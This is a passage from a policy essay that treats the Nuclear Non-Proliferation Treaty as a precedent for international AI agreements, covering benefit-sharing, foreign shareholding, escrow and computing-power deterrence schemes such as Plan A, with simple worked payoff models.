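The treaty let the leading states keep their nuclear weapons while the others agreed not to acquire any. The nuclear powers gave up little by promising not to transfer weapons, since they already had good reasons not to arm other states. The world's arsenals kept growing after 1968 and reached about 70,000 warheads in 1986. They have since fallen to roughly 12,000, more because of the end of the Cold War and agreements between Washington and Moscow than because of Article VI, the treaty's disarmament clause.

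The treaty is therefore evidence about offering laggards benefits in exchange for not catching up. It doesn't show whether a leader would stop in exchange for benefits, because nobody asked the leaders to stop. The bargain even strengthened their position by reducing the number of potential rivals.

The treaty still bears on benefit-sharing, which depends on laggards preferring a share of the benefits to a race. On this point, the treaty's record looks good. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do: the original five; India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty; and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) calls the treaty's record on stopping the spread of weapons impressive by historical standards. But the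 benefits may not be why so many states complied.

### Whether civilian aid discourages a bomb

Nuclear aid can work against its purpose because much of it is useful for weapons too. Let V be the value of a bomb to a state and K the cost of building it. Without aid, the state builds one if V is greater than K. Aid gives the state benefits worth A, which it will lose if it builds a bomb, but it also lowers the cost of the bomb by R. The state now builds one if

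V > K + A − R

Aid therefore discourages a state from building a bomb only if A is greater than R. Suppose a bomb is worth 50 to the state and costs 60, so the state doesn't build it. If aid lowers the cost by 30 (R) and offers benefits of 15 (A), the right-hand side falls to 45, which is less than 50, so the state builds the bomb. If the benefits were 40 instead, the right-hand side would be 70 and the state would not build it.

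A includes only what the state can still lose. Once a reactor is running and its engineers are trained, the supplier can't take back their knowledge, so A shrinks while R stays the same. Aid that has to continue, such as fuel deliveries, keeps A higher.

India is the best-known example of aid that went wrong. The plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The United States had supplied the reactor's heavy water.

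*Spreading Temptation*, a 2009 paper by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, tested whether such cases were typical, using data on more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear agreements from 1950 to 2000. It found that recipients of civilian aid were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed in building a bomb. The effect was strongest for states that faced military threats. Even apparently harmless help, such as training scientists, raised the risk.

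Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found a similar pattern in the IAEA's own aid in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014). States that received more technical help related to the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps that turn uranium into fuel and handle it after use, were more likely to pursue weapons. The finding is awkward for the peaceful-use bargain because the treaty's supporters present this aid as a reward for restraint. But the causation could run the other way, since a government that already wanted a bomb would have reason to ask for this help.

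Matthew Kroenig argued that Fuhrmann's conclusion was too broad. He attributed the danger to sensitive aid, such as plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium, rather than to ordinary civilian cooperation. If he is right, suppliers could keep R low by choosing what to share.

Nicholas Miller went further in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), finding that states with nuclear energy programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. Miller accepts that such programmes make a bomb technically easier to build, but they also attract foreign attention, which makes a secret weapons programme easier to detect. They also give a state more to lose from sanctions, which means a larger A in the condition above.

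Both results can be true, but of different states. A threatened state might exploit its new skills, while one that depended on imported fuel might not dare to. The evidence can't settle the matter, because only about 30 states have ever explored building a bomb and only ten have built one, including South Africa, which later dismantled its arsenal. With so few cases, how researchers classify a handful of states can change the result.

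### Whether the treaty changed behaviour

It is also hard to tell whether the treaty restrained its members or attracted states that didn't want a bomb. Suppose 80 states have no interest in a bomb and each has a 1% chance of starting a weapons programme, while 20 states are interested and each has a 30% chance. All 80 uninterested states join the treaty, but only five of the interested ones do. The average chance is then about 3% among members and 30% among non-members, even if the treaty has no effect.

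Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used each state's record of joining other treaties to estimate how willing it was to accept treaty commitments, and adjusted for that willingness when they compared NPT members with non-members. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

This is the best statistical evidence that the treaty matters, but the correction is imperfect, because a government can favor treaties in general and still want nuclear weapons. The result also does not show that civilian aid was responsible, since members also accept inspections and risk punishment if they cheat, and either could explain it.

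Many states that could have built a bomb had other reasons not to, and for some the reason was a nuclear-armed protector. Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber found in 2014 that states with security guarantees were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan, for example, had the industry to build them but relied on American protection.

Protecting powers also put pressure on their allies. In the 1970s, South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could have extracted plutonium for a bomb. The United States threatened the alliance and the financing of a South Korean power reactor, and South Korea cancelled the purchase in 1976. The threat to withhold civilian aid influenced South Korea, but it came alongside a much larger threat to the country's security.

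Miller argued in a separate 2014 study that such pressure works mostly by deterring states from starting weapons programmes, which is hard to observe. After American laws in the 1970s made the threat of sanctions credible, states that depended on the United States rarely started such programmes. The states that the United States did sanction mostly had less to lose, which makes sanctions look less effective than they are.

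Most other members had neither the means nor a strong reason to build a bomb. They gave up little by promising not to build one, so even modest aid was a gain. Sweden had the means, but its government had largely lost interest in a bomb by the time it signed the treaty in 1968.

Civilian benefits probably helped make the treaty acceptable to states that were giving up little, but they seem to have mattered less to states that felt threatened. By analogy, countries with no frontier AI industry might accept restrictions on AI in return for civilian benefits alone. China has a real chance in the AI race and no protector to restrain it, so it would probably also want its security fears addressed.

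### The bargain in 2026

The treaty's members review it about every five years. The conference of April and May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The treaty remains in force, with 191 parties.

A sentence about Iran was the final obstacle. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the American delegation insisted on saying that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

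Article VI caused a wider dispute. The United States, Russia and China criticised one another's nuclear policies, but Flatoff and Kimball found that all five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. One deleted passage stated that the treaty's indefinite extension did not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons. The other members had given up their power to end the treaty when they agreed to that extension in 1995, and 31 years later they could not get the nuclear-weapon states to repeat this assurance in writing.

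BASIC's *A Broken Bargain?*, a commentary on the conference, argues that this imbalance does more damage to the treaty than any single crisis. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February without a replacement, while pressure on states such as Iran continued. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the nuclear-weapon states that if they did not keep their own promises, they should not assume that others would keep theirs.

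So far, nearly all of the non-nuclear states have kept their commitments. One explanation is that disarmament was never their main reason for complying, which would fit the evidence on security guarantees and lack of interest. A leader in AI might conclude that it could also break a vague promise without losing the laggards' restraint. But most NPT members were not close to being able to build a bomb, whereas China could resume an AI race quickly.

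Members also disagree about the civilian help they are entitled to under Article IV. *The Priorities for 2026 NPT Review Conference (4)* (2026), from Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna, claims a right to every stage of the nuclear fuel cycle, including enrichment, and rejects any restriction based on fears about weapons. The treaty does not mention enrichment by name, but it limits the Article IV right to peaceful activities that comply with Articles I and II. At the conference, the United States replied that Iran had enriched uranium to levels with no civilian purpose. An AI agreement that promised "peaceful uses" without listing them would invite the same argument.

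The United States offered some help by proposing Project ASCENT, which would promote uses of nuclear technology other than power generation. These include medicine and farming, where aid usually does less to help a state build a bomb than aid for nuclear power does. European Leadership Network's *The NPT after New York* counts the proposal among the conference's positive signs.

Iran's complaint goes beyond civilian technology. In March 2026, a month into the war with the United States and Israel, a spokesman for its parliament's national security commission wrote that membership in the treaty "has yielded no benefit", according to The Express Tribune's *Iran weighing possible withdrawal from Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*. The spokesman also complained that the treaty had not protected Iran from attack by nuclear powers. The peaceful-use bargain never promised such protection, but without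 it Iran's government may see little value in the treaty's other benefits. The day after the spokesman's statement, a member of parliament introduced a bill to withdraw, according to Arms Control Association's *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT*.

Iran has not left the treaty. On November 23, its foreign ministry said that it had not decided to leave, although the secretary of its Supreme National Security Council had said that it might if the attacks resumed (Sputnik, *伊朗外交部：伊朗目前仍是《不扩散核武器条约》缔约国，尚未决定退出*, 2026). Iran has restricted inspections instead. In July 2025, its president signed a law that suspended access for IAEA inspectors until the country's nuclear sites were secure. An analyst quoted by DW thinks this suits Iran better than withdrawal because it keeps other states uncertain about Iran's intentions, which leaving would openly declare.

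A leader in an AI agreement could similarly remain a member while finding reasons to keep inspectors out of its data centres. It could also continue to receive payments unless each one depended on a completed inspection.

### AI proposals modelled on the treaty

In 2024, the legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe adapted Eisenhower's slogan in *Chips for Peace*, a proposal for the United States and its allies. Members would regulate their frontier AI, share the benefits of safe systems with other countries, and work together, mainly by controlling the supply of advanced chips, to stop non-members from undercutting these commitments. The United States would have to regulate its companies and share some of the gains, but it could continue developing AI and keep its lead.

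Belfield worked out a similar bargain in more detail the same year. An International AI Agency would set safety standards, check compliance and share benefits, much as the IAEA does for nuclear energy. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states that met the agency's standards. This copies Article III, which allows members to supply nuclear material only under safeguards.

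The chips would be a better inducement than nuclear aid in two respects. They go out of date within months or years, so a buyer state would keep needing new ones and would still have a lot to lose by breaking the rules. They are also easier to withhold. Belfield reports that each controlled nuclear-related good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. Those companies are all in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

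But chips do far more than medical isotopes to help a laggard catch up. Belfield compares training AI to enriching uranium, which would make advanced chips more like enrichment equipment than ordinary civilian aid. In the condition for nuclear aid, both A and R would be large, so the agreement would depend on whether inspectors could see how buyers used the chips.

Belfield's plan requires more of the leader than the NPT did, because American companies would have to follow the same safety standards as everyone else. They would notify the government of their largest training runs and might eventually need approval for them. But the agency would aim to promote frontier AI as well as make it safe, so the leader could keep advancing. Belfield also expects the first members to be American allies, without China, which would leave the main race unrestrained.

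The plan shares the treaty's fairness problem. Belfield acknowledges that critics could object to dividing states into those allowed to have a dangerous capability and those that are not, and expects chip importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to resent losing access to chips. China might also see the agreement as hostile, although the agreement would at least give it a way to regain access to chips that the United States already withholds.

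In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute ask the leading AI state to give up large new training runs. Their draft agreement would create a coalition, led by the United States and China, that bans new runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for smaller runs above 10²². The ceiling is low, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation. Owners would have to keep any group of more than 16 H100s, or equivalent top-end chips, in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s were worth about $500,000 in total in 2025.

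Members would also have to stop research towards superintelligence, because better methods could make a limit on computation ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for three years, a training run at the limit could achieve what would have taken 27 times as much computation when the agreement began.

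In return, members could keep using existing AI and developing specialised systems such as self-driving cars. The draft also suggests offering other countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and using sanctions where these incentives are not enough.

| Agreement | What the leader must do | Can it keep advancing? |
|---|---|---|
| NPT | Keep weapons from other states, help with civilian uses, negotiate on disarmament | Yes |
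| Chips for Peace | Regulate its companies, share benefits, help control chips | Yes, under safety rules |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Meet common safety standards, sell advanced chips only to compliant states | Yes, under safety rules |
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | Stop large training runs and research towards superintelligence, accept monitoring | No |

The last of these is the only one that tests whether a leader would comply when it has the most to lose, and it offers the leader no special payment. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its technological lead, but argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to persuade it to do so.

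Whether it would be enough depends on how bad the leader considers a disaster. In the earlier example, where the prize is worth 300 and complying is worth 100, a leader that put the risk of disaster at 10% and valued disaster at 0 would need a payment of 150 to stay. It would stay without payment only if it valued disaster at −1,500 or lower. Someone who took extinction seriously might easily assign a value that low, but a government that mainly feared a costly accident would not.

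The draft is also not a triggered agreement. Scher and colleagues want to stop before AI can do most AI research, because a later pause would have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones. This is a serious problem for a peaceful-use bargain that starts when research automation arrives. By then the newest models could do the research that the agreement restricted, so letting members use them freely would also help members cheat. The agreement could limit members to older models or supervise their use of newer ones, but either restriction would make the benefits worth less to the laggards and reduce the income of the companies that had stopped.

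## What can be shared, and what would guarantee it

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) describes three kinds of benefit that states can share: the resources used to build AI, access to finished systems, and money. These benefits differ in how much they are worth to a laggard and in whether the leader can take them back. Some would also help the laggard build the AI that the agreement restricts.

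### Resources, access and money

Computing power is the most flexible resource, because a country can use it to train new models, adapt existing ones or run applications. It is worth most to a state like China, which has engineers and data but too few advanced chips. A country with few engineers would gain much less, because computing power, data and engineers are each of limited use without the others. The laggard that values computing power most is therefore also the one most able to build restricted AI with it.

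The leader can cut off computing power that it rents out through the cloud, but it can't recall chips it has exported. A cloud provider could also check what kind of work its customers are running and stop a forbidden training run. Dennis and colleagues suggest that future chips could have built-in limits on their use, though the technology needs much more research. The leader can't take back training methods, data or technical skills once another country has them.

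Access to a finished system saves the recipient the cost of developing its own. If people use a model over the internet, its owner can monitor them, restrict what the model will do and cut them off. The owner loses this control by publishing the weights. In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, Justen lists other ways to limit access. The leader could share a model that specialises in healthcare, slow a general model down, or offer models one to three generations behind its best.

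These limits make a model less useful for AI research, but also less valuable to the recipient. An old model still benefits a country with no frontier AI industry. But China was about eight months behind in August 2026, so a model older than that would offer it little.

Money is often more useful to recipients than goods of the same value, because they can spend it on whatever they need most. The money could come from companies' profits, taxes, or an international fund that owned shares in AI companies and paid out the dividends. The fund's payments would rise as those companies became more valuable, which is probably also when AI would disrupt the recipients' economies most. The leader can stop future payments but can't recover money already spent.

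| Benefit | Can the leader take it back? | Does it help build restricted AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Rented computing power | Yes, at once | Yes, unless the provider checks how customers use it |
| Exported chips | No, though they go out of date | Yes |
| Training methods, data and skills | No | Yes |
| Use of a model over the internet | Yes, at once | Only if the model is good at AI research |
| Published model weights | No | Yes |
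| Cash | Only payments it has not yet made | Only if cash can buy chips and expertise |
| Shares in AI companies | Only by seizing property | Only if the recipient can sell them or learn the company's secrets |

### Five objections to sharing

Dennis and colleagues consider five objections to benefit-sharing, and some of their replies are better than others.

Sharing may be unnecessary if markets spread the benefits anyway. People in more than 150 countries have downloaded free models such as Meta's Llama 2, and the price of using leading models has fallen quickly. Dennis and colleagues reply that heavy use is still expensive in poor countries. At the prices they used, moderate use of one leading model cost about $18 a month, or 9% of monthly economic output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. About a third of the world's population also lacks reliable internet access. Falling prices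 weaken this reply every year, but they also weaken the leader's bargaining position, because nobody will hold back in return for something they would get anyway.

Governments may also be unwilling to pay. In 2023, only five of 31 wealthy countries exceeded the UN foreign aid target of 0.7% of national income. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with low-risk projects, such as internet infrastructure and AI tools for farming or healthcare, some of which could also help the donor's companies win customers. These projects could build trust but would do little to persuade China to give up a race.

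A third worry is that sharing makes AI more dangerous. Wider access could help people misuse AI, and a laggard given enough help may join a race it would otherwise have stayed out of, because it now has a chance of winning. Dennis and colleagues propose audits, reporting rules and access over the internet instead of published weights. These safeguards suit benefits the leader can monitor, but would do little to control how a state used published research.

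Leading states will probably be least willing to share AI when it matters most to their security. This is a serious problem for a triggered agreement, because that is when they would have to keep their promises to share. The leader could withhold the capabilities most relevant to security, but Dennis and colleagues accept that this would be difficult and might make what is shared less valuable.

Finally, the leader could use benefits to coerce the recipients. It could restrict trade in a technology that would otherwise have spread, then demand concessions for lifting the restriction. Or it could let a country come to depend on its AI for public services, then threaten to cut off access. Dennis and colleagues reply that recipients should help design the arrangements and that leading states should offer credible assurances. This is reasonable, but they don't explain what would make an assurance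 credible to a country that already depends on the leader's systems.

### When a benefit becomes power

Justen classifies a transfer as benefit-sharing or power-sharing by its effect on the balance of power, so transfers of the same form can fall into either category. A committee seat is a benefit if the committee discusses AI safety, but it is a share of power if it comes with a veto over the leader's next model. Even a purely defensive gift can change the balance of power. If the leader gave a rival better missile defences, for example, the rival would have less to fear from a nuclear attack.

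Money is Justen's standard example of a benefit, though Justen adds that very large payments start to look like power-sharing if the leader can't revoke them. For example, if the United States irrevocably promised China even 1% of American economic output every year, China would receive about $300 billion annually, more than its official defence budget.

How far the payments shifted the balance of power would depend on what China could buy with them. If the agreement controlled the supply of advanced chips, China couldn't use the money to build a rival AI programme, but it could still buy ships and missiles. Providing hospitals and power stations instead of cash would make little difference, because China could spend the money it had planned to use for them on its armed forces. The United States would also lose power by giving up the threat to stop paying, however China spent the money.

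The same $300 billion would be benefit-sharing if the United States divided it among a hundred countries with no frontier AI industry. It would help their citizens a great deal without bringing any of the countries close to rivalling the United States. Justen's distinction is therefore useful only when the recipient and the sum are specified. For China, a share large enough to compensate for giving up the hope of winning would probably also be large enough to change the balance of power.

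### The problem with taking a share back

If the leader can withdraw the laggard's share, the laggard has a reason to comply but also becomes dependent on the leader. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that had planned around a benefit could be worse off after losing it than if it had never had it. Making the share irrevocable removes this danger, but then the laggard can take it and race anyway.

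Suppose racing is worth 30 to the laggard and the leader offers a share worth 40. Let q be the laggard's estimate of the chance that the leader will eventually take back whatever it can, even if the laggard complies.

If the leader can withdraw the whole share, complying is worth 40(1 − q) to the laggard, which is at least the 30 it would get from racing only if q is 25% or less. If the leader can't withdraw any of it, complying is worth 40 but racing is worth 40 + 30 = 70, so the laggard will race however much it trusts the leader.

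Splitting the share doesn't solve the problem. If 20 of it is irrevocable, the laggard keeps that 20 whether it complies or races, so the 20 has no effect on its choice. The part that the leader can withdraw, V, still has to satisfy

V(1 − q) ≥ 30

It must therefore be worth 60 if q is 50%, and 300 if q is 90%.

An irrevocable share can still help in two ways. If racing might end in a disaster, a laggard that raced would risk losing the share too. A 50% risk of disaster would make the 20 worth only 10 to a laggard that raced, which would lower the 30 in the condition to 20. The share might also include something the laggard could use to punish the leader for breaking its promise, which would be power-sharing and would lower q.

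A better share would be one that the laggard loses if, and only if, it breaks the rules, whatever the leader wants. Someone other than the leader would have to judge whether the laggard had broken them and be able to enforce that judgement.

### Foreign shares in the developer

Property law already protects some assets from the government of the country they are in. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes relying on this protection for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly everything people can. One or more companies would develop AGI under government rules, and people and governments around the world could buy shares in those companies.

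Bostrom's main example is a single American company in which foreign governments, including rivals, could buy shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. All shares would carry an equal right to profits, but some would have 10 or 1,000 times as many votes as others. Only citizens of countries that had agreed to rules on responsible AI could buy shares with extra votes. The US government would promise not to nationalise the company, tax away its profits or force foreigners to sell.

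Several things would discourage breaking that promise. Wealthy and influential Americans would own shares too, so they would want to defend shareholders' rights. The company could keep some of its data centres and model weights abroad. Foreign governments could also hold cryptographic keys, and the data centres would run only while enough governments kept sending signed messages. If nine countries held keys and at least four had to send messages, for example, any six could stop the data centres by withholding theirs, but five could not.

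These protections would be weakest when the leader was close to a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom acknowledges that an enormously profitable AI company would be a tempting political target, and that national security would be a ready excuse to seize it. Washington could divide the shareholders by freezing only foreigners' shares. The keys would stop only the data centres that had them, so a government with the model weights and enough new chips could continue elsewhere. Even without seizing anything, the United States could ban exports of the best systems, leaving foreign shareholders with dividends from a technology they were not allowed to use.

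The leader would gain more from this design than from most others. Foreigners would pay for their shares, so the company would receive money at once, and most of the tax on its profits would go to the United States. Washington would still regulate the company and could stop it from releasing unsafe products.

Foreign ownership could also reduce the leader's gain from defecting. In the earlier example, with a prize of 300 and a 0.5 risk of disaster, the leader needed a payment of 30 to stay. If foreigners owned 20% of the prize, it would be worth only 240 to the leader. Defecting would then be worth 0.5 × 240 − 20 = 100, the same as complying, and the leader would stay without a payment. This works only if the prize is income that the leader has to share. Foreign owners would get no share of military dominance, and a government willing to break the agreement might also seize their shares.

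The shares would restrain the laggard only weakly. China could own 20% of the American company and still run its own AI programme, although success in that programme would reduce the value of its shares. Bostrom concedes that shareholding would not persuade America's rivals to abandon their programmes at present. It might make the programmes seem less urgent, and it might persuade rivals to stop if everyone could see that racing was extremely dangerous. His main defence is that a nationalised American project would give rivals even more reason to race, because they would have no stake in it.

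Shareholders earn less when a pause stops a company from advancing, so a foreign government with a large stake would have the same reasons as American investors to end the pause early.

### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes putting governments in charge instead. Its model is Intelsat, the international consortium that built a global network of communications satellites. Members' votes depended on how much they invested and how much they used the network. The United States dominated at first, but other countries gradually gained influence.

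The founding members of the AGI project would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, together with four countries important to chipmaking: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Others, including China, could join later. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁷ operations unless the project approved them. Forethought divides ownership as follows:

| Owner | Share |
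|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| Other eight founding members | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| Later members and companies, which would buy their shares | 23% |

Countries outside the project would receive part of the profits, access to the models that the project chose to release, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. A country that attacked members or conducted large training runs without permission would lose its good standing, and with it these benefits and all trade in AI.

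Half of the 10% would go to countries in equal parts and half in proportion to population. China has about 17% of the world's people, so it would receive about 0.9% of the project without buying any shares. In the earlier example of the United States and China racing for 10,000 units, China would have accepted even 0.9% of the total if it thought the United States had more than about a 51% chance of winning. But 0.9% of the profits would not protect China if the winner used its power against it.

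The voting rules would protect other countries better than simple American control would. With 52% of the votes, the United States could decide ordinary matters alone, but major decisions, such as when to release a model or whether a country was in good standing, would need two-thirds. The United States couldn't expel a country by itself, but it could block any major decision it disliked, including one to enforce the rules against itself.

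Votes matter only while the leading state respects them, so Forethought also proposes physical safeguards. The project would encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founding members. Half of its computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all the founding members would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres.

Dividing the weights protects a stored model better than one in use. An American data centre running the model would normally need a usable copy, which a government might be able to take by force. The switches are a stronger safeguard, but Forethought suspects that the United States would never accept them. It suggests a weaker version in which each founding member owns some of the chips and can destroy only those. The United States would then keep its own half even if the others destroyed theirs.

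The design also postpones the hardest negotiation. The treaty would be temporary, and members would agree on permanent terms within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. By then, the United States might be much stronger than when it signed.

The United States would have several reasons to join. Other members would share the costs and provide skilled researchers, and the chipmaking countries could guarantee American companies first access to the best chips. Those countries could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment if the United States refused. Forethought argues that the threats need not be very credible, because the United States would keep a majority of the votes and so give up little by joining. For the same reason, the project would do little to reassure America's rivals. American allies would control the switches, and China, the laggard most able to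 race, would have none.

Intelsat's history is discouraging on this point. Bostrom notes that the Soviet Union and other socialist countries built a rival satellite network, Intersputnik. They did so even though satellites threatened their independence far less than another country's superintelligence would.

### Plan A and mutual destruction of computing power

The AI Futures Project would let rivals catch up and give each of them the means to punish the other. Its scenario *AI 2040*, published on July 9, 2026, sets out this recommended course as Plan A. In the scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, explained the plan's four principles in a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*:

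1. Buy time by banning very rapid progress through automated research.
2. Publish how companies train frontier models.
3. Allow companies in many countries to catch up.
4. Make progress reversible, so that if the agreement fails, each side loses the computing power it has built since signing.

The second principle would share power in a way that the United States could never reverse, since nobody can make published research secret again. Under the fourth, which applies to computing power, the United States would build its new data centres in a country within China's reach, such as Mongolia, and China would build its own in Canada. Each side's chips would need regular encrypted messages from the other side to keep working. If one side broke the agreement, the other would stop the messages and destroy its rival's data centres, without attacking its rival's home territory.

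The plan thus lets each country withdraw its rival's computing power. A leader close to a decisive advantage would know that it could lose most of its chips if it defected. Whether this would deter the leader depends on how quickly the laggard could act and whether it would want to.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* considers a scenario in which the world's stock of computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures forecasters estimate that each tenfold increase makes an uncontrolled burst of AI progress about five times as fast. A burst that would have taken a year at the start would then take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Even a few days' delay in detecting it could be fatal. A defector might also copy its new models to a safe place before its data centres were destroyed.

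The laggard, China, might also decide not to retaliate, because if it destroyed America's data centres, the United States would destroy China's. Under Plan A, the United States would have 35% of the world's computing power in 2040 and China 20%. Each country would also keep in storage, beyond the other's reach, as much computing power as it had before the agreement, and the United States would have ten times as much in storage as China. By retaliating, China would go from having more than half as much computing power as the United States to having a tenth. It would also lose many of its factories and robots, because the plan exposes these to attack too.

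Nuclear deterrence requires less of the side that makes the threat, because a nuclear power threatens to destroy an enemy that has already attacked it. Under Plan A, China would have to strike first, in response to research, knowing it would then lose its own data centres. If its government were no longer convinced that AI was dangerous, it might prefer to keep the data centres and try to catch up.

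Forethought suggests letting AI systems destroy the data centres without human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could ruin both economies. It leans towards a different plan, in which countries stop building chips and let software improve slowly. A defector would then have less computing power to race with, although software improvements are easier to steal.

False alarms are a particular concern because there may be no clear sign of a violation. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas experts could argue for weeks about whether a research project was dangerous. The plan has no procedure for settling such disputes. In one episode, the American and Chinese presidents bargain and threaten each other until they agree to ban a technique. The critique adds that a country whose economy depended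 less on AI might destroy everyone's data centres simply to gain an advantage. One of the plan's authors replied that even an agreement this loose would be better than the current race, and offered to adopt a better procedure if anyone proposed one. That may be true, but each government would have to accept a new and definite danger from its main rival to reduce a danger from AI that it might doubt.

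The United States would give up most of its lead, so it would have to gain a great deal in return, and part of that gain is safety. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo argues that a leading power has more reason to restrain itself over AI than over nuclear weapons. A country's nuclear arsenal is very unlikely to turn on it, and a president couldn't easily use the arsenal to become a dictator at home, but superintelligent AI could make both possible.

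The other part is wealth, because in the scenario the paced economy still roughly doubles every year in the 2030s. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, argues that a surplus this large could satisfy everyone, including people who want fast progress. In the worked example, with a prize of 300 and a 0.2 risk of disaster, the leader needed a payment of 120. If such growth raised the value of complying from 100 to 200, the leader would need only 20. Plan A is therefore meant to make compliance attractive in itself. But the leader has to believe the forecast and accept that China would be in a much stronger position if the agreement collapsed.

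China would get what Astral Codex Ten calls an "enforced tie", which is better than losing. Other countries would get data centres on their territory, access to AI and a share of future wealth in return for following the rules. Astral Codex Ten calls this a nice gesture that isn't strictly necessary, since those countries could do little with AI alone. They would have no way to punish either power for withdrawing these benefits.

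Kokotajlo and the other authors put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5% to 20%.

### Deposits with a third party

Escrow would be simpler than any of these designs. Each state would deposit something valuable with a neutral third party and get it back if it complied. A state that defected would lose its deposit, perhaps to its rival. Justen suggests escrow as one way to penalise a state that breaks an agreement and calls the idea speculative, but states have used escrow successfully. In January 1981, the United States moved about $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an account that Algeria's central bank controlled at the Bank of England. Algeria released the money after Iran freed 52 American hostages. That exchange took place within a day, and everyone could see whether the hostages had left. An AI agreement would have to last for years, and its violations would be less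 obvious, so someone would have to judge whether they had occurred.

A deposit works as a penalty that the leader pays in advance. In the worked example, with a prize of 300 and a 0.2 risk of disaster, a deposit of 68 would close the gap between what the leader would need and what the laggards would pay. With a prize of 600, the leader would need 360, so the deposit would have to be 308. The leader might not have that much to deposit, since it is more than three times what complying is worth to it.

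The leader would gain nothing directly from its own deposit, though it might agree to one if the laggards deposited their payments too. But a third party can protect the money only from a state it can refuse. A leader with a decisive advantage could take its deposit back by force, or might no longer care about losing it.

Escrow would be more useful combined with foreign shareholding. A trustee could hold a laggard's shares in the leader's AI companies and pass on the dividends whenever inspectors confirmed that the laggard had complied. The leader couldn't stop the payments at will, and the laggard would lose them if it raced. This comes closest to a share that depends only on the laggard's conduct, although it would still depend on the companies paying the trustee.

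### Rival offers to other countries

The United States and China already offer AI benefits to other countries without having to restrain themselves. In December 2025, the United States launched Pax Silica, a partnership to secure the supply of minerals, chips and other inputs to AI. Its early members included Japan, South Korea and Britain; Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined in early 2026. American policy is also to export complete AI systems and to "decrease international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries". IMD, a Swiss business school, quotes this policy and sees it as an attempt to create a new form of strategic dependency. Carnegie Endowment (2025) similarly recommended using chips as leverage in deals with countries that could side with either power.

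In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai. The organisation would help developing countries gain access to AI and a say in the rules for it. China presents it as an alternative to letting a few countries and companies control the technology.

This competition raises the price of third countries' cooperation. Suppose a Gulf state would lose 5 by keeping its chips away from unapproved AI projects. The United States could buy its cooperation for 5 if nobody else were bidding. If China offered the state 20 to refuse, the United States would have to pay at least 25. An agreement between the two powers would end the bidding, so third countries might lose money even as the agreement made them safer.

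The effect on the payment needed to keep the leader in is less clear. Japan and South Korea make parts and equipment that American AI companies need, so they could impose some of the most painful penalties if the United States defected. Closer ties through Pax Silica might make them reluctant to do so. In the worked example, if the entire penalty of 20 disappeared, that payment would rise by 20.

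Chinese offers have the opposite effect. A country that can buy AI from China can more easily boycott American AI, and American companies have fewer foreign customers to win. If this reduced the leader's prize from 300 to 280, its price would fall by 10 at a 0.5 risk of disaster. But competition for customers would not reduce the military part of the prize. If the United States mainly wants the military part, the loss of its allies' threats would matter more, and the competition would make its compliance more expensive.
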